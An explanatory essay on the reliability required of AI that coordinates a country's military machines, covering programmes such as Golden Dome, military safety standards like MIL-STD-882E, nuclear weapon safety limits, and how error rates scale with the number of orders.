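# Reliability and error tolerance in AI that coordinates a nation's military machines

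## What a coordinating military AI is and what exists today

A coordinating AI gives orders, or recommendations that become orders, to many military machines at once. The machines may be radars, interceptor missiles, drones or ground vehicles, and they may be hundreds of kilometres apart. The AI assigns each radar a part of the sky to watch and each interceptor a missile to pursue, and it determines which vehicles stay put. The software in an autonomous weapon also makes choices, but it controls only a single machine.

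Such a system works inside command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces. Much of C2 is still slow manual work. Operators in air and missile defence work with documents, voice calls, text messages and hand calculations, according to Lockheed Martin (2026), an arms maker that is developing software to replace those steps. Armed forces want AI here because it is fast, and because interceptors are expensive and scarce, so one wasted on a badly chosen shot is hard to replace. But a defect that would spoil one drone's mission if it were only in that drone's software can spoil every drone's mission on the same night if it is in the software that directs all of a country's drones.

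### One order, from sensor to report

An order is one instruction from the coordinating AI to one machine, such as move, track, hold or engage. For example, if an object flew low across the country's coastline at night, the AI could order a machine to track it.

A coastal radar detects an object and measures its distance, bearing and speed. A minute later, a heat camera further inland detects a warm spot. Neither sensor identifies what it detected, and either could have picked up a civilian aircraft.

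The software now has to work out whether the radar and the camera have seen one object or two. If it decides they have seen one, it joins the reports into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is heading, and adds a guess at what the object is. The tracks and the positions of the country's own forces make up the fused picture. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026) describes a solicitation from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, for AI to do this fusion for space and missile threats. Fusion is hard, and the unit wrote that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". It wants results displayed within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two, with a confidence score on each alert.

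To choose an action, the AI then checks which interceptors can reach the object in time, how many each site has left, and what else is in the air. It has to consider the targets together, because an interceptor fired at this drone can't be used against the cruise missile behind it. It can also wait for a better look, but that leaves less time to act.

Interceptor drone 12 receives a short order to engage track 4051. A second drone is told to hold nearby, and the radar is told to keep following the object. Drone 12's own software then does the flying, and the drone may be unable to comply because its battery is low or jamming has cut its link.

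Last, the machine reports back and the sensors scan again to check whether the interceptor hit anything and whether it hit the right object. The AI adds the result to the fused picture and starts over. A false report of a hit causes harm later, when the AI stops looking for an object that is still flying.

### Three degrees of control

People can be involved at different points in this sequence. The AI has the least control when it only recommends options, and a person picks one and gives the order. It has more control when it assigns tasks by drawing up complete orders for many machines, which a person then approves or sends back. It has the most control when it issues orders without anyone's approval.

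Military documents call a system "human in the loop" if it does nothing until a person acts, and "human on the loop" if it goes ahead unless a person stops it. The second kind counts as the AI acting alone, even though a person is watching.

The same software can run at all three degrees of control. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its threat alerts to feed "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", as well as machine-to-machine links that drive command and control without a person reading the alerts. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the American missile shield programme Golden Dome, told a conference on September 14, 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more and more automation as the threat accelerates. On Guetlein's description, people would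 have less control when the system was busiest and a wrong order was most likely to involve live weapons. A claim about the degree of control therefore holds only for a stated situation.

### From SAGE to Golden Dome

Computers have helped coordinate military machines since the late 1950s, when the US Air Force began to operate SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Its large computers combined radar reports into one air picture and helped controllers guide interceptors. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan launched in 1983 as a shield against Soviet missiles, would have needed something much faster. Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper by a think tank that favoured the project, says the planned battle management system would collect data from heat-seeking sensors, give weapons what they needed to hit their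 targets, check which missiles had survived, sort decoys from warheads, and tell commanders how the battle stood. It would have had four or five minutes while the enemy's missiles were climbing under power, and less than forty for the rest of the attack. The paper recommended that people, not machines, make the decision to start the battle. Critics doubted that anyone could trust software of that size, and supporters answered that many small computers would be safer than one large one. The United States never deployed the system.

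Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presents Golden Dome as the fulfilment of Reagan's plan. President Trump ordered the programme in January 2025 to protect the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, using sensors and interceptors on the ground and in orbit. In his April 2026 Senate statement, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, Guetlein (2026) called it a "system of systems" whose components can all operate independently, and put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035.

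Golden Dome would change how air defences are controlled. An air defence unit today has its own sensor, interceptors and command and control (C2). Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the Army's space and missile defence command, told reporters in October 2026 that Golden Dome would separate these components and let them work together across the country. He summed this up as "any sensor, best shooter, right C2", according to Military Times. Once any radar can serve any interceptor, a person or a machine has to pick the best pairing from a very large number. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, said perhaps the biggest challenge is tying "probably a dozen or more" separate C2 systems into one screen.

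Nine companies are building that layer. Six formed the group themselves, and the Pentagon then added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. The government owns the technical baseline, and the companies decide among themselves what to build and who builds it. In March 2026 Guetlein said a live demonstration had shown their network to be "comparable" to what the Missile Defense Agency and the Army already had. That is a decent result for a group about six months old, but it means the new network had only caught up with the existing ones by then.

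The strongest public claim for AI control comes from a test in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Hegseth wrote afterwards that a system named Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" many drones and cruise missiles. In the same post, which NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) reprints in part, he also praised the "elite warfighters" who worked with the technology. He did not explain who, if anyone, approved each shot, so it is unclear whether the AI acted alone, as his wording suggests. Guetlein called it the most complex test in the range's history, with the most threats in the air, and said that it had met every objective he had set. He also warned, in Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026), that it was only a fraction of what the programme is meant to deliver by the summer of 2028.

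His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the programme's first two tests were meant to validate software and "sensor-to-shooter linkages", the paths by which a sensor's data reach a weapon. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that companies outside the programme came to watch. None of the three officials published the number of targets, the number of attempts or the rules under which the defenders operated. The evidence consists of statements by the people in charge, and NDTV Profit reports that Hegseth has moved to limit the Pentagon office that tests weapons independently. It seems safe to conclude that software linked sensors to weapons on one range and that the targets were brought down, but nobody outside the programme can tell how much of the deciding the software did.

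### The other programmes

The remaining American programmes are described in more modest terms, and most only recommend actions. Agent Network is a set of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting, for the US commands in the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The agents scan intelligence and operational systems and, within seconds, give commanders options based on what they find. The Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense) states in its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The network builds on the command-and-control work behind Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to The Space Review, Maven can already track targets, recommend available weapons to use against them, and cut the time from sighting to shot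 from hours to minutes. Systems of this kind fall within the definition because an option becomes an order when the commander accepts it.

The US Army is seeking a battle manager for the missile defences of Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific. It asked companies for proposals in June 2026, and by late August Lockheed Martin had shown a prototype at Fort Bliss, Texas, in a simulation of Guam. The prototype merged data from several air defence systems into one picture, continuously examined hundreds of tracks and recommended a response to each threat, and operators made the decision. This programme comes closer than any of the others to the sequence of steps above. Lockheed Martin also claims that it had the software running in the Army's laboratory within 24 hours of arriving. The company gives no figure for how often the recommendations were right or how often operators caught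 a bad one.

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, of different makes and in more than one domain, such as air and sea. The Pentagon opened a competition for the software on January 13, 2026 and reported progress on November 19, in an announcement carried by Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Officials describe the operator as "at the center", which suggests that a person sets the tasks and the software divides them among the vehicles. It is not clear whether that person approves each resulting order, or how large the fleet would be. The department has promised to publish the results when the competition ends.

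The Autonomous Warfare Command, sometimes mentioned alongside such systems, is an organisation, not an AI. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, that the target date is October 1, 2027, and that Congress has yet to pass the legislation. Until then, a team named Project Agincourt is to work out how the command will buy and use robotic systems. One of the team's two leaders, the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, also speaks for the Orchestrator, so software that directs large drone fleets is likely to be placed under the command. Hegseth has not described an AI that would direct all the command's machines.

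These programmes are all American, and they are no guide to how far China, Ukraine or the European states have got.

### How far this is from one AI running a nation's forces

On the public record, existing systems are a long way from an AI that coordinates a nation's military machines. Golden Dome comes closest in the territory it would cover, but it is a plan for air and missile defence and leaves out most of what an armed force does. Its first stage, planned for 2028, would guard against what Guetlein calls "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", and the full version would follow in 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could consist largely of the existing interceptor base in Alaska with a few alterations, some Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear command.

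In October 2026 officials had yet to settle the roles of the three main operations centres, including where one should be able to stand in for another, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*. The space-based interceptors are also at an early stage. Guetlein explained in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) that in August their developers were finishing the first of four gates, which covers design and component tests. Only the fourth gate tests an interceptor as part of the wider architecture. He warned the same week that the programme would stop at whatever it had already delivered if Congress did not find funds for 2027.

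Secret systems could be further along than the public ones. The Pentagon has not disclosed Golden Dome's architecture, and Guetlein has mentioned a successful test in autumn 2025 whose details he cannot discuss.

Some officials also want more automation. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argued in August 2025 that Golden Dome's battle management must be fully autonomous because hypersonic and massed attacks leave no time for human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. The Army has a more mundane reason to automate, since it wants to need fewer people. ExecutiveGov gives the example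 of staff who check that timing data match the satellites' clocks. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the C2 system could also migrate to American forces overseas, which would put more machines under the same code. Porter's argument about time is serious for missile defence, where the incoming missile's flight time sets the deadline, but much weaker for a supply vehicle or a patrol drone, which can usually wait for an answer.

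### Fault, failure and reliability

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the system, from a failure, which is the moment the system does not do what it should. Suppose a technician mapping a no-fire zone places its southern edge two kilometres too far north. The fault exists from the day the map goes into the software, and it may have no effect for months. The failure occurs when a target flies into the strip that the map wrongly shows as open, and the AI orders an interceptor to fire over a village.

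An AI that learned its behaviour from data can have faults that don't come from any single wrong entry or line of code. For example, if its training images included no fishing boats with tall radar masts, it may mistake one for a warship, and an engineer could not find the fault by reading the program.

Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When a radio burns out, the radio has failed. The dead radio is a fault in the regional network, which fails only if orders stop getting through.

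Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of orders. A drone that completes 99 flights in 100 in calm weather may do far worse under jamming. A 99 percent chance of working for an hour is much weaker than a 99 percent chance of working for a month. Someone must also have written down what is required, or two honest people can look at the same order and disagree about whether the AI failed. Hegseth used the word "flawlessly" for the White Sands test, but without the number of attempts and the conditions, we can't judge from that how reliable the system is.

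### An invented country

Nobody has published how many orders any of these programmes gives in a day, so the numbers in this example are invented. A country has one coordinating AI and 10,000 machines, divided into 50 regions of 200 machines each. Every region has a mix of radars, interceptors, drones and vehicles. Each machine receives 100 consequential orders a day, meaning orders that could do real harm if they were wrong, such as to fire, to hold fire, to cross a road or to stop watching a stretch of coast.

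That makes 20,000 orders a day in each region and a million a day for the country, or between eleven and twelve every second on average. In an attack, the orders would come unevenly, with quiet hours and then thousands in a minute. The figures are rounded to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe Golden Dome or any other real programme. The count would be the same whether the AI recommended actions, sought approval for them or acted alone.

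## What "no tolerance for error" means

In the invented country, a general might announce that the coordinating AI has no tolerance for error. She could mean that she will not accept a single wrong order. She could also mean that a wrong order would lead straight to serious harm because nothing in the system would stop it. The second meaning describes the system itself, so it would stay true even if she dropped her requirement.

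An inability to absorb errors and a demand for no errors can each exist without the other. A cheap drone with one motor can't absorb a motor failure, but nobody demands a perfect motor, because the owner can send another drone. A general can forbid late fuel deliveries to a base even if it has a week's fuel in its tanks and could absorb a short delay.

How much error a system can absorb depends on slack, on time, and on whether anyone can undo the act. Slack is spare capacity, such as a second interceptor or another radar that covers the same sky. Time matters because an error does no harm if someone corrects it before it takes effect. If it takes *d* to notice the error, *c* to correct it and *h* for the harm to occur, people can correct the error in time when

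*d* + *c* < *h*

Suppose the AI sends a truck towards a bridge twenty minutes away that is too weak to hold it. An operator notices the mistake after four minutes and needs one more to send a new order, so the order reaches the truck in time. If the AI sends an interceptor at the wrong aircraft and the interceptor's flight lasts forty seconds, the same operator's new order comes more than four minutes too late.

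Engineers can reduce harm by making wrong orders rarer or by making the system better at keeping them from doing harm, and the two gains multiply. If one order in 10,000 is wrong, and checks stop 99 of every 100 wrong orders, one order in a million does harm. Without the checks, the AI would have to give wrong orders a hundred times less often to achieve the same result. This assumes that the checks work on the mistakes the AI makes, which they won't if, for example, the checker uses the same faulty map as the AI.

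### The argument for demanding no error

Calls for near-perfection are common in this field. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a study of AI aids for air and missile defence from the US Naval Postgraduate School, want "the highest standards of reliability and safety" before anyone relies on such aids in battle. The argument for going further, and accepting no error at all, rests on four premises:

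- Some orders cannot be undone.
- Orders come faster than anyone can correct them.
- The first real use allows no second try.
- One mistake can harm a whole country.

If all four are true, nobody can deploy the AI, watch it fail and then repair it, so it has to work correctly from the start.

Most orders can be reversed. A vehicle can turn round, and a radar can point somewhere else. An order to engage becomes final when the interceptor hits, or earlier if the interceptor can't accept a command to abort. An order to hold fire is just as final once a cruise missile has flown out of range. This supports a very strict limit on errors in orders to fire or hold fire, and a looser limit for most other orders.

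The premise about speed confuses the rate of orders with the time available to correct each one. Eleven or twelve orders a second are too many for one person to read, but whether an order can be corrected in time depends on how long it takes to do harm. Like Porter's argument for full autonomy, the premise is strong for missile defence and weak for most vehicles and patrol drones. It is strongest in a large attack, when operators also have the least attention to spare.

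Whether a defender gets a second try depends on the enemy. Small drone raids recur, so a defender can learn from the first one. A large ballistic missile attack may happen only once, and the quiet years before it teach the defender little about it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) add in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and that war produces such tasks. This claim is too absolute, but an AI's behaviour is hardest to predict in unfamiliar situations.

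The claim about harm to a whole country concerns what safety engineers call societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. Individual risk is one person's chance of being killed in a year. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. A coordinating AI that made fewer mistakes than the operators it replaced might lower individual risk in an average year but raise the chance of a single disaster that kills thousands. How far one mistake can reach also depends on how many machines people choose to put under the control of the same software.

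Together, the premises apply only to a small class of orders, those to fire or not to fire in a large, fast attack. They show that an error in such an order could be catastrophic, but not that anyone can build a system that makes no errors.

### Objections to demanding zero

Nobody has achieved zero error in any comparable system. Molloy (2021), a US Army officer, calls a standard that allows no failure under any circumstances "hypothetical" in *Project Governance for Defense Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest safety rules in existence, yet Rowan concludes in *A Perfect Record* that their risk "can never be fully eliminated".

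A demand for zero errors also can't help a buyer choose between an AI that errs once in a thousand orders and one that errs once in a billion, because both fail. It also tempts officials to claim that their system has passed. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, quotes military statements made after nuclear weapon accidents that an accidental explosion was "essentially impossible". Weaver thinks such overconfidence slowed work on safety.

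People make mistakes too, and some argue that an AI should only have to do better than they do. Molloy proposes that autonomous weapons should perform 50 to 75 percent better than people before full fielding, and that systems that supply targeting data should perform 10 percent better. If operators misidentify one aircraft in 1,000, and "better" means fewer errors, an autonomous weapon would be allowed to misidentify one in 2,000 to one in 4,000. Molloy asks for more than human performance because the public forgives soldiers for mistakes it would not forgive in a machine. He stops short of a stricter standard because waiting also leads to deaths. He relies on a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars, which found that releasing cars 10 percent safer than human drivers would save more lives over time than waiting for a 75 or 90 percent improvement.

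The comparison with cars is weak. Cars crash separately, and their makers learn from millions of ordinary journeys, while an air defence system may face almost no real attacks before the one that matters. Molloy also reports that a strict car-industry standard allows ten mistakes per billion hours, against 10,000 for human drivers. That is a 99.9 percent reduction, far more than the margin he recommends for weapons. His tiers also fit a coordinating AI badly. An AI that only recommends targets would need to be 10 percent better than people, but the same software would need to be at least 50 percent better if its owners let it fire without approval.

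Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard altogether, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Molloy concedes much of this. He warns that a machine may do well where people usually fail, meet the benchmark on average, and still fail at things people find easy. He also doubts that anyone can measure the human error rate. A soldier who learned to recognise a Russian tank from photographs will do much worse under fire, and may not see the tank at all. Human performance is useful as a minimum, since there is little reason to replace operators with something worse, but matching it doesn't show that an AI is safe enough to direct a whole country's weapons.

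Failing to act is also an error. An AI that never fires will never hit a friendly aircraft, and it will let every missile through. Suppose the AI estimates a probability *p* that an object is hostile. Let *F* be the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft and *M* the harm of letting an enemy missile through. Firing does less expected harm than holding when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

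*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missile would do four times as much harm as a mistaken shot, the AI should fire whenever the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 0.2, but if the mistaken shot would be four times as harmful, it should wait until the probability reaches 0.8. Better sensors reduce both kinds of error, but with given sensors, fewer of one means more of the other. Somebody has to decide how much worse one error is than the other, because data can't settle that, and a requirement that mentions only "error" leaves the decision unstated.

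### A miss, a friendly aircraft and a false warning

Suppose an interceptor has a 0.8 chance of hitting its target. If there is time for a second shot after a miss, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. A third shot would raise it to 0.992. The defence can tolerate a miss because it has spare interceptors and a few more seconds. These figures hold only if the shots are independent. If both interceptors fly to the same wrong position, the second barely raises the chance of a hit.

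A system that tolerates misses well can still have no tolerance for mistaken identity. Suppose the target is a friendly fighter whose identification equipment has broken. The second interceptor now makes things worse, because it raises the chance that the defence shoots down its own pilot to 0.96. Cruz and colleagues list attacks on non-hostile targets among the hazards of AI in ship defence, and link this hazard to the AI's training data. Safeguards such as a radio call, a second sensor or a corridor in which the AI may not fire have to come before the launch. After the launch, only an abort command can help.

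A false warning of nuclear attack could be worse than either, and the United States has survived several. On November 9, 1979, data simulating an attack got into NORAD's live warning computers, and screens at several command posts showed many Soviet missiles. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers meanwhile checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected an attack, and called off the alert within minutes.

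On June 3, 1980, a chip failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other headquarters. When there was no attack, the equipment kept sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the failed chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed missiles on the way, and bomber crews started their engines. But the sensors showed no attack, and the numbers on the displays changed in ways that made no sense. The fault caused another false alert three days later.

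Safeguards mostly outside the computers contained these errors. The sensors provided a check that did not depend on the faulty equipment. Officers had some minutes to make calls, because a missile from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour to arrive, although one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. The first responses were reversible, since fighters can land and crews can shut down their engines. People also doubted what they saw. None of these safeguards would have helped if software had launched missiles based only on the displayed count.

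### Replacing zero with a stated limit

Engineers usually decide how bad each possible accident would be and how often they could accept it, rather than writing "no error" into a specification. The main American tool for this is the Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. It sorts possible accidents, which it calls mishaps, into four categories of severity. Catastrophic mishaps involve a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical mishaps involve lesser harm, such as a permanent partial disability, and marginal and negligible mishaps involve smaller harms still.

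Engineers then estimate the probability. Frequent means that the mishap is likely to happen often in the life of an item. Improbable means that people can assume it will not happen in that time, and generally that its probability is below one in a million. The combination gives a level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
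| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the standard, a mishap that could kill someone is never rated "low" risk, however unlikely it is. Designers can remove it from the risk table only by eliminating the hazard, and the standard does not count training, warnings or doctrine as elimination. An AI that can fire at a friendly aircraft therefore still poses that hazard, even if its operators have strict instructions to prevent it.

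The table rates how serious a risk is, but it doesn't forbid any. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further measures, so the limit depends partly on which official decides. The table also has no category above catastrophic. One death and the loss of a city get the same label, which is a weakness for a system whose worst failures could be national. And "one in a million" means little without a unit, because one wrong order in a million would mean about one a day in the invented country.

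Software needs separate treatment because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as a motor does. A presentation from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, quotes a military handbook that requires analysts to assume software will fail, with a probability of one, unless analysis supports a lower figure. The standard then classifies software by how much control it has, using five categories: autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault tolerant, influential and no safety impact. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that software with more control over hazardous functions needs more work to assure its reliability. A coordinating AI that fired without approval would probably belong in one of the top two categories, and one that only recommended actions would usually be lower. In effect, the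 standard limits the risk of a mechanical part with a probability and the risk of software with a required amount of analysis and testing.

That approach is sensible for ordinary programs, but it leaves a gap for AI. A speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference noted that 882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. By then the Pentagon had chartered a working group to update the standard. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega counted 62 gaps in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a progress report from the Pentagon's engineering office, and described a possible successor, 882F, which still needed approval. A limited amendment in September 2023 addressed harm to civilians, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists that version as current. The Air Force still cited 882E on May 1, 2026, in a local safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026),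 so 882F had probably not been issued by then.

### One in a billion

"No tolerance for error" comes closest to being official policy in nuclear weapons. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories teach the requirement as "always/never", meaning that a weapon must always work if the president authorises its use and never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because a switch that prevents an accidental explosion can also jam and prevent an intended one. Weaver recounts that when Sandia's engineers wanted to add such switches to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that they would reduce reliability.

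Even a requirement that nuclear accidents "never" happen had to be expressed as a number. An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It concluded that the probability of an accidental explosion should be at most one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Different agencies later used different units, so it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

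In 1968, Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation. It must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a crash or a fire. The Department of Defense gives the same two limits as design requirements for all US nuclear weapons. The limits apply to each weapon, and the United States had about 30,000 in 1968, so a limit of one in a billion for each comes to about three in 100,000 for the whole stockpile.

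Sandia's safety engineers concluded that nobody could measure the odds of an accidental nuclear detonation, because too few weapons had been in accidents to represent the many kinds of accident that were possible. The absence of a detonation in past accidents was also poor evidence of safety. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the crash damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation.

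So the engineers changed the design instead of refining the estimate. They burned circuit boards and found that insulation, wires and switches behaved unexpectedly. They then put the parts that could cause a detonation behind barriers that block stray electricity. Electricity can reach those parts only through a "strong link", a mechanical switch that stays safe when damaged and opens the path only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Other essential parts fail early in a fire, so the weapon becomes useless before its barriers fail. Weaver argues that these physical features justify claims of one in a million and one in a billion without nuclear tests.

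This is good evidence that engineers can approach "never" for one narrow event, but it applies poorly to a coordinating AI. Walske's limits cover malfunctions in the weapon before it receives its arming signals, not a proper order given for a bad reason. Every American warhead could have met the one-in-a-billion limit on the morning of the 1980 false alarm, and a president who believed the display could still have started a nuclear war. The errors that matter most in a coordinating AI are likewise wrong orders carried out by working machines.

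In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that have no equivalent for AI. They also judge current safety methods insufficient to guarantee the behaviour of the most capable models in military use. There is currently almost no evidence that could support a claim of a one-in-a-billion failure rate for such a model's judgement.

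### Whether the limits are loosening

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that the push for military AI is weakening safety limits that took decades to establish. In their account, elected representatives, regulators and experts decided how much risk from nuclear technology the public should bear, and engineers then had to show that a system stayed within that limit. They cite Safety Integrity Levels, the strictest of which allows a protective system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They say AI companies have replaced such limits with general benchmarks and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, and that neither shows a model is safe enough for a stated military use. One of their examples is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. It ended with the creation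 of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

The bluntest reply, which they quote to attack it, came from Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Such remarks rest on the argument that falling behind China is itself a danger. Molloy argues more carefully that too strict a limit keeps out systems that already do better than people. This is a fair objection to demanding perfection but not a good reason to avoid stating a limit, since nobody can tell whether a limit is too strict until it is stated.

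The charge is unproven as it applies to the numbers themselves. The evidence from Khlaaf and Myers West concerns how companies and officials test AI, and the matrix in 882E is still in force. But the standard lets an official accept a high risk, so practice can become looser without any change to the text. Hegseth's move to limit the Pentagon's independent weapons testers would make that harder to detect.

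In May 2026, by contrast, a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme to report, track and analyse AI incidents and fix their causes, with protection for people who disclose them. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the proposal, whose details were still vague. Such a register would provide a count of what has gone wrong, which this dispute badly lacks, but it would not limit what the Pentagon may field.

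## How the number of machines raises the reliability required

Suppose the AI in the invented country gets one consequential order in a million wrong. The commander of a single machine that receives 100 such orders a day could expect a wrong one about once in 27 years. The general responsible for all 10,000 machines could expect one every day. The AI's error rate is the same in both cases, but the general is responsible for 10,000 times as many orders.

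If *n* is the number of orders and *p* is the probability that any one of them is wrong, then

expected wrong orders = *n* × *p*

With *p* at one in a million, the invented country looks like this:

| Machines | Orders a day | Expected wrong orders a day | Average time between wrong orders | Chance of at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 27 years | 0.01% |
| 200 (one region) | 20,000 | 0.02 | 50 days | 2% |
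| 10,000 (the country) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 day | 63% |

The last column needs a second formula. Each order is right with probability 1 − *p*. If orders go wrong independently of one another, all *n* are right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so

chance of at least one wrong order = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a million orders a day, 63 percent of days have at least one wrong order. The figure is below 100 percent because some days have two or three wrong orders and about 37 percent have none.

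A buyer can also start from the number of wrong orders she will accept and work back to *p*. The AI gives about 3.65 billion orders in ten years, so to expect only one wrong order in that time, she needs a *p* of about 2.7 in ten billion. For a single machine, 2.7 in a million would be enough. The error rate must fall in proportion to the number of machines, so ten times as many machines need a rate ten times lower. At 2.7 in ten billion, the chance of at least one wrong order in the ten years is still 63 percent. A 99 percent chance of none requires a *p* of roughly three in a trillion.

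The arithmetic is the same whether one AI or many people give the orders. If 10,000 soldiers each gave 100 orders a day and got one in a million wrong, the country would also have one wrong order a day. If they got one in 10,000 wrong, it would have 100 a day, and replacing them with the AI would be a large improvement. But with a single AI, one product has to meet the standard for the whole country. An engineer who has only worked on single drones may think one error in a million is superb. Coordination may also increase *n*, since software can give a machine new orders far more often than a human staff can.

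An average *p* doesn't show which kinds of orders the AI gets wrong. Suppose 10,000 of the million daily orders are to fire or hold fire, and the AI gets one in 10,000 of those wrong but only one in a million of the rest. It would then give about two wrong orders a day, and about half of the errors would be in orders to fire or hold fire, which make up only one percent of the total.

### When errors are not independent

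The first formula holds whether or not errors are independent, because an order with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong adds one millionth to the expected number of wrong orders, whatever happens to the others. The second formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if one error makes another neither more nor less likely.

Suppose the AI makes no errors except on one day in 10,000, when it sends every machine one wrong order. The average is still one wrong order a day, and *p* is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one wrong order on a given day falls from 63 percent to 0.01 percent. The country would go an average of 27 years without a wrong order and then have 10,000 in one day.

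For a given average *p*, the chance of at least one wrong order can't be lower than *p* or higher than *np*. The upper limit holds however the errors are related, so if the expected number of wrong orders in ten years is 0.01, the chance of having any is at most one percent.

Self-driving cars provide some data on clustering. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. At two of the four companies, Cruise and Zoox, the monthly counts varied about as much as independent events would. The variance was about twice as large at Waymo and three times as large at Pony AI. Waymo's cars seemed to be improving slightly when the analysis assumed independence, but the improvement was indistinguishable from chance once it allowed for the extra variation.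 The data cover exits from autonomous mode, not crashes. Each car also drove itself, whereas machines that take orders from one AI have more ways to fail together, so the 63 percent is an idealised figure.

Pan and colleagues warn engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of separate AI components without evidence that they fail independently. They cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together.

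### Chains of steps

Many missions consist of steps that must all go right. Suppose that moving an air defence battery to a new site takes twenty steps, from choosing the site and checking the bridges to reconnecting the radar. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole move succeeds with probability

0.99<sup>20</sup> = 0.82

If one step in a hundred fails, nearly one move in five fails. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the move succeeds 98 percent of the time. For the move to succeed 99.9 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.995 percent of the time.

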